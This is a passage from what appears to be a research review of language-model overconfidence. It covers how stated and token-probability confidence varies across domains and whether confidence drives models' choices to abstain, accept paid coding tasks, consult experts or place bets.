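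Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers also built a test that varies only the difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by 24.6 percentage points. For the 20-year range, the figures were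 80.5% and 92.0%, so the models were underconfident by 11.5 points. Between the two ranges, confidence rose by 46.3 points while the real probability rose by 82.4, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56.

The models varied widely in how steeply their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated this slope, where 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

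On some tasks, even recent models can barely tell when they are likely to succeed. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could identify the hardest tasks on a graduate economics exam, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Average confidence still differed reliably between models, so a confidence rating was a better indicator of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right.

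Chance can exaggerate the pattern further. An unlucky set of questions lowers a model's measured accuracy in a domain and raises its measured overconfidence by the same amount. When domains are then sorted by accuracy, the unlucky ones fall to the bottom and look overconfident. Using half the questions to sort the domains and the other half to measure overconfidence would avoid this. Chance could account for several points of overconfidence in Ceylon, which had 90 questions, but not in COBOL, which had 1,000 and a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

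*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether its result is purely statistical. An agent that acts on inflated confidence does equally badly either way, but the explanation affects where to expect overconfidence. If regression to the mean is responsible, a model will overrate itself wherever it does worse than usual and can't tell, even in a subject its training covered heavily.

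### Domains that break the rule

Models don't necessarily overrate themselves when they can tell that they know nothing. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were about facts that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to report 25% confidence in these answers, which is correct for a blind guess among four options. The better models were right more than 25% of the time, so they were underconfident.

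The other questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the exact wording of well-known texts. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and exact wording, but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. Each type had only 50 questions, so small differences between types mean little.

Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*). All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average confidence of 73.8% and an accuracy of 69.3%, while GPT-5.2 had an average confidence of 80.1% and an accuracy of 65.3%. Nel also reports a much larger calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this is probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes",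 but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, so it seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose.

Nel breaks down Claude Opus 4.5's results by subject, giving accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On cryptocurrency, the model got only 36% of 11 questions right, but its Brier score was 0.240, so its confidence in its wrong forecasts can't have averaged more than about 61%. In the "Mentions" category, it got 53% of 19 questions right with a Brier score of 0.357, so its confidence in its wrong forecasts must have averaged at least 65%. These scores don't support Nel's suggestion that calibration gets worse in subjects like cryptocurrency, where events are less predictable or training data is scarcer, but the samples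 are too small to rule it out.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that the best and worst categories differ from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on weather, with a Brier score of 0.126, and Claude Opus 4.1 on geopolitics, with 0.102. Sports was Sonnet 4.5's worst category, at 0.195, but one of Opus 4.5's better ones in Nel's test, at 0.193. Human forecasters are uneven too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on two prediction markets and found that prices in political markets were persistently underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

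Some models state such high confidence in every domain that it can't differ much between domains. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of factual question, including award winners, rivers and regions of countries. When each question had one right answer, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 94.8% stated confidence and 48.0% accuracy, so it overrated itself by 46.8 points on average. Its confidence was higher in domains where it was more accurate. But because confidence can't exceed 100%, an average of 94.8% over six domains means that confidence was at least 68.8% in each.

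As with Kim and Kang's prompts, the direction of the gap can depend on how confidence is measured. When Wang, Ni and colleagues measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed, average confidence on the same questions was 51.3%, close to the model's accuracy. On questions with six right answers, accuracy rose to 61.7%, but agreement fell to 35.9% because the model kept switching between right answers. Its stated confidence on those questions was 92.3%. In a domain whose questions have many right answers, the same model could therefore look badly underconfident when measured by agreement and badly overconfident when measured by stated confidence.

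The subject can also affect how a model puts a given probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of probabilities and had them choose a description such as "very likely". They presented the same kinds of numbers as forecasts about floods, cancer, drug allergies, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. The subject changed how well the descriptions matched the numbers, though it barely affected GPT-5.4. No subject was consistently better or worse, and high-stakes subjects as a group weren't either. The experiment doesn't measure overconfidence, because the models were describing probabilities they had been given, not judging their own answers. It does suggest that some differences in stated confidence between domains may come from wording.

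### Results from late 2026

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on very different tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It also estimated its chance of settling each one. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs checked by computer.

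The model's estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, and its AUROC was 0.714. Part of the gap also arises because the model listed only conjectures to which it gave high estimates. This favours conjectures whose estimates happen to be too high, which is another form of regression to the mean. This result therefore can't be used to estimate how far the model would overrate itself on a random sample.

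*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Overconfidence can therefore differ considerably between frontier models on the same task.

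| Task | Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at death, within 1 year | 11 models | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 11 models | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 | Michael and colleagues |
| Facts with one right answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 94.8% | 48.0% | +46.8 | Wang, Ni and colleagues |
| Forecasting events | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 | Nel |
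| Forecasting events | GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 | Nel |
| Question answering by agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 82% | about +16 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Unsolved conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 | Khaitan and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the mathematicians asked for an estimate before the attempt, whereas the other figures concern an answer the model had given or was giving. This timing can matter more in some domains than in others. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured confidence before and after solving, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much less calibrated on logic after working through the problem but only slightly less on trivia.

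### What specialised training does

A model may know little about a specialised field and still be able to tell its better answers from its worse ones. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models on general questions, academic subjects and medical entrance exams. When GPT-4.1 judged single answers of its own, its accuracy fell from 65% on the general questions to 56% on the academic ones and 42% on the medical ones. Its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, went from 0.71 to 0.62 and 0.64. The much smaller Ministral 3B was right on only 20% of the medical questions, but its AUROC there was 0.65, up from 0.57 on the general ones. The models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore didn't steadily worsen as the questions became more specialised, though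 these figures don't show how much the models overrated themselves.

Further training on a field's own material might not improve a model's self-assessment in that field. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general version of Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version that other developers had trained further on medical text. When choosing the right definition of a medical term, the general model was correct 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When deciding whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, the general model was correct 58.8% of the time and the medical model 53.1%.

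The medical model was also more overconfident. On both tasks, its answers with high token-probability confidence were right less often than the general model's. On the jargon task, only the medical model was wrong in 368 cases, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary word as jargon. Its mistakes included "tablet" and "addiction". Its average preference for the wrong option was equivalent to about 95% confidence, compared with about 84% for the general model when only that model was wrong.

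This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun warn that other features of UltraMedical's training could explain the difference. It shows that a medical model can overrate itself in medicine more than a general model does. But because Keng and Sun measured calibration only on medical tasks, their results don't show whether the medical model overrates itself more in medicine than in other domains, such as law.

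Evidence from models that answer questions about medical images is mixed. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average calibration error of 44% for LLaVA-Med, a medical model they describe as persistently overconfident, and 28% for Molmo, a general model. They suggest that training on examples from a specialised field may damage calibration. But the gap is smaller between LLaVA-Med and LLaVA-NeXT, a more closely related general model with an error of 33%. Another medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest error of the four, at 26%.

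Du and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Med's error to supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. MedVLM-R1 learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites an opposing account by Xie and colleagues, in which supervised training tends to produce calibrated confidence and reinforcement learning produces overconfidence. The four models differ in too many other ways to show which account is right. Before any correction, all four had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, so their stated confidence was nearly useless for picking out right answers, whatever their training.

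In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. The model's accuracy hardly changed, but its calibration and discrimination improved, including on medical and legal questions outside its training domains. Training a model to judge itself, unlike training it on a subject, therefore seems able to change how much it overrates itself in a field without changing how much it knows about that field.

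### Do people show the reverse?

Both Heath and Tversky's students and most of the models overrated themselves more where they were less accurate. Models usually overrate themselves more in rare programming languages and on hard questions. The students did so in their strong subject, but "strong" meant the subject they rated themselves as knowing better, and they were right less often in it than in their weak one.

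None of these studies of models sorts domains by how familiar they feel, which a real contrast would require. The closest substitute is the popularity of a programming language, because popular languages probably appear more often in training text. On that measure, models overrate themselves less in familiar domains, unlike the students. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to rate its knowledge of each subject as a whole, and then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions from that subject.

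People may also adjust their confidence better than models do when they are unsure. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models with human volunteers on the same kind of questions. The two groups were about equally overconfident when they claimed to be certain. People's overconfidence shrank as their confidence fell, and when they put their chances at 50%, they were right 54% of the time. The models' overconfidence didn't shrink in the same way.

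Models tend to state the most confidence in the domains where they do best, but their confidence varies less across domains than their accuracy does. A model that acted only on its stated confidence would therefore attempt the most in its strong domains, where it overrates itself least. It would also attempt too much in its weak domains, because its confidence there, though lower, still exceeds its accuracy.

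## Does higher confidence make a model act?

Overconfidence in a domain can make a model bolder there only if its confidence affects what it does. Two detailed studies find that it does, one by Kumaran and colleagues, who let models decline trivia questions, and one by Barkan and colleagues, who let them turn down paid programming work. Other experiments suggest that it does not. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models kept answering as the penalty for mistakes rose, and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's confidence on a question and how long it reasoned about it.

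A correlation between confidence and action doesn't show that one affects the other. Oddly worded questions might lower a model's confidence and separately make it abstain. A model might also already be inclined to act and then report a confidence that fits. The most useful experiments therefore measure confidence before offering the model a choice, or change the confidence and see whether the choice changes too.

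### Declining trivia questions

Kumaran and colleagues gave each of 1,000 short factual questions four possible answers. For example, one question asks who won an engineering award in 2010, and the wrong options include Linus Pauling and the Golden Gate. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

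In the first of four phases, the models had to pick an answer. The researchers used the token probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so they rescaled them with one constant per model, fitted on 1,000 other questions. This brought confidence closer to accuracy without changing how the questions rank by confidence.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The confidence figures came from the first phase, so the decision to abstain couldn't have affected them.

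| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it declined | Accuracy on the rest | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | about 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The fourth column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers in the second phase. The last column is the threshold in the S-shaped curve that relates confidence to action. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Its threshold of 77% is uncertain, because the published coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone put the halfway point at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The prompt set no reward or penalty, so there is no basis for calling any of the thresholds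 too high or too low.

Kumaran and colleagues then checked whether something other than confidence explained GPT-4o's choices. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. They also measured how closely Wikipedia articles matched each question, and summarised the question's topic and wording in ten numbers. On a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, roughly ten times that of difficulty, the Wikipedia match or the strongest of the ten numbers.

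Topic and wording still made a small difference. At equal confidence, some of the ten numbers predicted abstention better than chance. This could mean that GPT-4o was bolder on some topics than others, but the numbers mix a question's topic with its wording, and together they capture only 23% of the variation between questions. Confidence alone didn't fully explain abstention either. It scored 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over knowing only the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

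### Changing confidence inside the model

In the third phase, the researchers tried to change the model's confidence directly, using activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations from two kinds of situation, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations while it works on something new. If the difference represents confidence, adding it should make the model behave more confidently, and subtracting it should make the model behave less confidently.

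This requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in whether its answers were right.

They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

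Accuracy fell only slightly, but Gemma answered far more questions, so wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to about 43%, and right answers from about 20% to about 50%. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, Gemma would score 6 or 7 points per 100 questions whether it was steered towards low or high confidence. If each wrong answer instead deducted 3 points, it would lose about 21 points when steered towards low confidence and about 79 when steered towards high confidence.

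Steering might have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing its decision rule, meaning how much confidence it needed before answering. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each possible route contributes to an effect. They attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the decision rule. The shares are approximate because effects on an S-shaped curve don't add up exactly.

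The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between Gemma's best answer and the option to abstain. But Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when that gap was negative. A change in the gap would therefore explain much of the change in behaviour, whatever caused the gap to change. The steering pattern has a similar problem. The researchers built it from questions that differed in this same gap, so it may reflect a general readiness to answer as well as an estimate of being right. The experiment clearly shows that an internal change can make Gemma much bolder without making it more accurate, but it's less clear that the change was in Gemma's confidence that its answers were right.

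### Following an instructed threshold

The fourth phase changed the rule for when to answer, not the models' activations. The prompt told each model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance was above a given threshold. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase still strongly predicted whether it abstained, with an effect about as large as the threshold's (1.09 and 1.03 on the common scale). A model that followed the instruction exactly would start abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. GPT-4o was more cautious, and when it was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

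The original instruction had little effect on Gemma. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about a third above that. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a 100% threshold. The researchers chose the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. With that prompt, Gemma's choices depended on both its confidence and the threshold. This shows that Gemma can apply a threshold to its confidence, but not that it does so under ordinary instructions. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" would need to check whether the wording has any effect.

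### What stated confidence measures

The results so far are based on token-probability confidence, but Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words after the first phase. Stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding stated confidence to token probabilities improved predictions of abstention.

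*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, including four that reason at length before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence without being told that another choice would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well on average.

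A simple threshold could produce such a difference. If a model shows its answer whenever its stated confidence is above 70%, stated confidence will predict the decision perfectly, however poorly it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that don't reason at length, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). So part of stated confidence seems to reflect readiness to stand by an answer rather than evidence that the answer is right.

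This argument relies on token probabilities capturing nearly all the evidence about correctness that stated confidence contains. They often don't for models that reason at length. In four of seven comparisons on those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

Gemma 4 31B's activations give further support. Just after the model answered, and before it chose whether to show the answer, its activations predicted that choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Kumaran also changed how often the model abstained by steering it with a pattern tied to its stated confidence. The pattern came from a stage when the model could not abstain, so this test avoids the overlap that weakens the earlier steering experiment.

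Stated confidence and action may share an internal cause. If some domains make a model readier to commit to its answers, it could both state higher confidence and act more often there, even if it isn't right more often. The high stated confidence would then accompany the boldness without causing it. Getting the model to state lower confidence might not make it more cautious unless its readiness to commit also fell.

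### Choosing between answering and asking an expert

You, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test of the link between confidence and action in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. They gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions from the sciences, humanities and social sciences. A model could answer by itself or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. Consulting the expert usually lost the model points. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing.

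With no penalty for mistakes, a model should answer alone when its confidence is at least the expert's accuracy minus the points deducted for asking. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.1 points, the threshold is 0.70.

All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions where they were least confident, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth where they were most confident. The researchers measured confidence with a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert. According to their fitted curves, doubling the odds that a model's own answer was right reduced the odds of asking for help by 30% to 61%, depending on the model.

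You et al. found a weaker link in another experiment, in which eight models stated their confidence in words and could request an answer from a larger model. One model always stated the same confidence. For the other seven, doubling the stated odds of being right cut the odds of requesting an answer by 11% to 32%. The two experiments used different questions and different sets of models, so the type of confidence may not be the only reason for the difference.

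These results support a link between confidence and action, but not that the models follow a sound decision rule. The same models responded weakly, and sometimes in the wrong direction, to changes in the cost of asking and in the expert's accuracy.

### Paid contracts for Python code

Barkan and colleagues studied decisions about whether to begin a task. These are closer to the decisions an agent faces than the small decision to decline a trivia question, which a model can answer at once. Their first experiment measured only confidence. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks and asked each model for its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. Their prompt included a warning that failure later would be "a very costly mistake".

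All the models overestimated how many tasks they would solve, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models overestimated less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it failed. A declined contract paid nothing. The model gave its estimated chance of success and its decision together, and after each accepted contract it was shown the result and its total profit so far.

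To make half the contracts achievable, Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They then drew up all 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks and filled each place with a task of the right kind. (For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit.) If a model accepts a share h of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

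0.5h − 0.5f.

Accepting every contract or declining every contract earns nothing on average, while accepting all the solvable ones and no others would earn $0.50 per contract. A model that can tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones will still earn very little if it accepts nearly all of them. For example, accepting 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.04 per contract. A stricter model with about the same ability to tell them apart might accept 66% of the solvable contracts and 34% of the unsolvable ones, which earns $0.16 per contract.

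By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its average profit stayed near zero. At the ninth contract, every model still estimated its chance of success at more than 50% on average, even though it could do only half of the tasks.

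Sonnet may have changed partly because models were told in the prompt that failing an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future". This could have lowered both a model's estimates and its willingness to accept contracts. The tasks were also unusual because either all the original models could do a given task or none could. Ordinary work includes many tasks between these extremes, where the odds of success may be harder to judge.

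### How rational were the decisions?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates, and did poorly because the estimates were too high. To test this, they grouped each model's contracts by how much money the model had made so far, and looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the threshold.

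This shows that decisions and stated confidence went together, but the score was high partly because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same decisions they then used it to predict. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a threshold of zero correctly predicts 95% of its decisions, even if confidence plays no part in them. The models also stated their decision right after their estimate, in the same reply, so they may have been keeping the two consistent. The trivia experiments avoid this problem by measuring confidence separately.

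In the second step, the researchers checked whether the thresholds fitted a model that always prefers more money. Let u(w) be the value a model places on having w dollars. At its threshold p, it should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

If p is 0.70, for instance, gaining the next dollar adds 0.30/0.70, or about 43%, as much value as losing a dollar takes away. The researchers found that u always rose with money for every model, as it should for a rational decision-maker, but the equation guarantees this result. If the value of one dollar is positive, any threshold between 0 and 1 makes the value of the next dollar positive too, so this step couldn't have shown the models to be irrational.

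Barkan and colleagues call the models risk-averse, which here means that their threshold in the equation is above 50%. A 50% threshold maximises average profit when gains and losses are equal. But the prompt told the models to decline any contract unless they were confident of success, so a high threshold may reflect that instruction rather than a dislike of risk.

The experiment still supports the simpler explanation for excessive boldness, that a model applies a threshold to inflated confidence. These models used a higher threshold than the payoffs required, but they took on too many contracts because their confidence estimates were high enough to pass it.

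### Confidence during a long task

An agent can also decide partway through a task whether to carry on. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software problems that each required changes to an existing program. The models could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command. After each action, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

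The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but for most models they didn't. All ten models were overconfident. On average, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates more informative. But their confidence also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail, and by the later steps their estimates distinguished success from failure less well than at the start. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

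This experiment didn't test whether confidence affects action, because the models had no reward for giving up. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success. But the experiment suggests a risk for agents that continue as long as their confidence stays above some threshold. If confidence rises with every step, an agent on a hopeless task becomes less likely to stop the longer it continues.

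### Larger bets on likelier outcomes

Most real decisions also involve how much to commit. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The three started each run with a million units of a fictional currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds. After every 25 questions, they received feedback on which predictions had been right.

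The models bet more on predictions that turned out to be right. Bets of up to 1,000 units were correct 73.9% of the time, and bets from 1,001 to 10,000 were correct 76.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.1% for bets from 10,001 to 40,000 and to 98.8% (168 of 170) for larger ones. Todasco treats the size of a bet as a signal of confidence, but the study didn't measure confidence in any other way, so strictly speaking it shows only that larger bets were more often correct.

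Part of the pattern may come from timing. The 150 bets in each round couldn't total more than the money available, so the average bet in the first round was at most about 6,700 units. By the start of the last round, the models had about 4.3 million units on average, enough for an average bet of nearly 29,000. Their accuracy also rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, as they learned how good the other models were. Large bets would therefore tend to come later, when predictions were better anyway. But even the last round's average accuracy is well below 98.8%, so the largest bets must have gone to predictions that were safer than most.

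The models in the pilot were betting on other models' answers, so it doesn't show whether a model would bet too much in domains where it overrates its competence. Many of the bets may also have been easy to judge, since the three strongest current models among the six got 93.3% of the questions right.

### One kind of task at a time

None of these studies compares domains. Barkan and colleagues used only programming tasks, and the betting pilot used only maths and logic. The trivia questions and the questions from You and colleagues cover many subjects, but the researchers fitted each model's confidence curve to all subjects together. The studies therefore show that confidence affects action, but not whether the threshold is the same in each subject.

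Pooling subjects could even hide a difference in their thresholds. Suppose a model switches sharply from abstaining to answering at 60% confidence in history and at 90% in chemistry. A single curve fitted to both subjects would have a threshold in between, and the switch would look gradual. GPT-4o's switch was gradual in the trivia experiment, which could mean that its decisions were noisy everywhere or that it used different thresholds for different kinds of question. Fitting a separate curve for each subject would help distinguish these explanations, and the questions that You and colleagues used are already sorted by subject.

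The models tested are also one or more generations old. The trivia experiment relied mainly on GPT-4o, and the newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off. Kumaran's follow-up shows that the link also holds in some models that reason at length. You et al. ran a shorter test on 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it measured how the models responded to the cost of help, not to their own confidence.

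## Why do models sometimes act against their stated confidence?

A model can give an event a high probability and then bet against it. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) reports that this happened often in a test of seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calls the mismatch an action-belief gap. This finding seems to conflict with the experiments in which confidence predicted whether a model would answer a trivia question or accept a contract. The conflict could come from how researchers measured confidence, how they offered the choice, or how well models use numerical odds.

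### Betting on future events

Each model had $100 to bet on either outcome of an event at a stated market price. If "yes" has a price of 0.25, a bet on it makes money on average whenever the true chance is above 25%. To check that the models understood this, Pal and colleagues first offered bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. In one version they told the models to value every dollar equally, which makes it best to bet all $100 on the underpriced side. In the other, they told the models to maximise the average logarithm of their money. The best share to bet is then

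(p − m)/(1 − m),

where p is the chance that the chosen side wins and m is its price. For a fair coin with a price of 0.25, this is 0.25/0.75, or a third of the money. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right sum every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever picked the wrong side. The strongest models managed this even though one worked example in the logarithmic prompt was wrong. It recommended a bet of $13.30 on "no" where the formula gives $40.

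The main experiment used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, with the site's forecasts as prices. The researchers measured each model's confidence without showing it the price, then gave it the price and asked for a bet. Each model picked the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models picked the other side more than half the time. In the logarithmic version, not betting at all would have brought most models closer to the bets their confidence implied.

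The models may have changed their estimates when they saw the price, which would be reasonable because each price summarised the views of at least 100 forecasters. Moving part of the way towards the price could explain why a model bet the wrong amount, but not why it bet on the wrong side, because the same side would still look underpriced. If a model's initial belief in "yes" is b, the price is m, and the model gives its initial belief a weight w between 0 and 1, then its new belief is wb + (1 − w)m. This differs from the price by w(b − m), which has the same sign as b − m. For example, a model that starts at 70% and sees a price of 0.45 might drop to 50%, but it should still bet on "yes", only with less money.

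A model that fully adopted the price as its own estimate would have no reason to prefer either side. Because the prompt required a bet, it might choose arbitrarily and match its earlier confidence about half the time. That could explain some mismatches, but not why some models matched less than half the time.

Some models may have backed the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model thinks "yes" is 60% likely and the price of "yes" is 0.80, it should bet on "no", but a model that confuses "likely" with "good value" would bet on "yes". The coin test couldn't reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The betting prompt also told the models to form their own estimate first and let them reason about it, so they may have reached a different probability from the one the researchers had measured, especially where the measured probability came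 from the token probabilities of a one-letter answer. Asking for the probability again after showing the price would help separate these explanations.

A model's choices of side in the two versions had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets weren't simply random. But both versions showed the same price, and the models may have been reacting consistently to that price rather than acting on a stable belief of their own.

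### Search tools and challenges from users

Pal and colleagues found a moderate link between confidence and action in their other two experiments. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt told them that the tool gave reliably correct answers and that they should use it only when unsure. Since "unsure" has no exact meaning, the researchers checked only whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. Most of the correlations were positive, but the correlation was about zero for Mistral when confidence was measured by what the model stated, and for Llama when it was measured by token probabilities.

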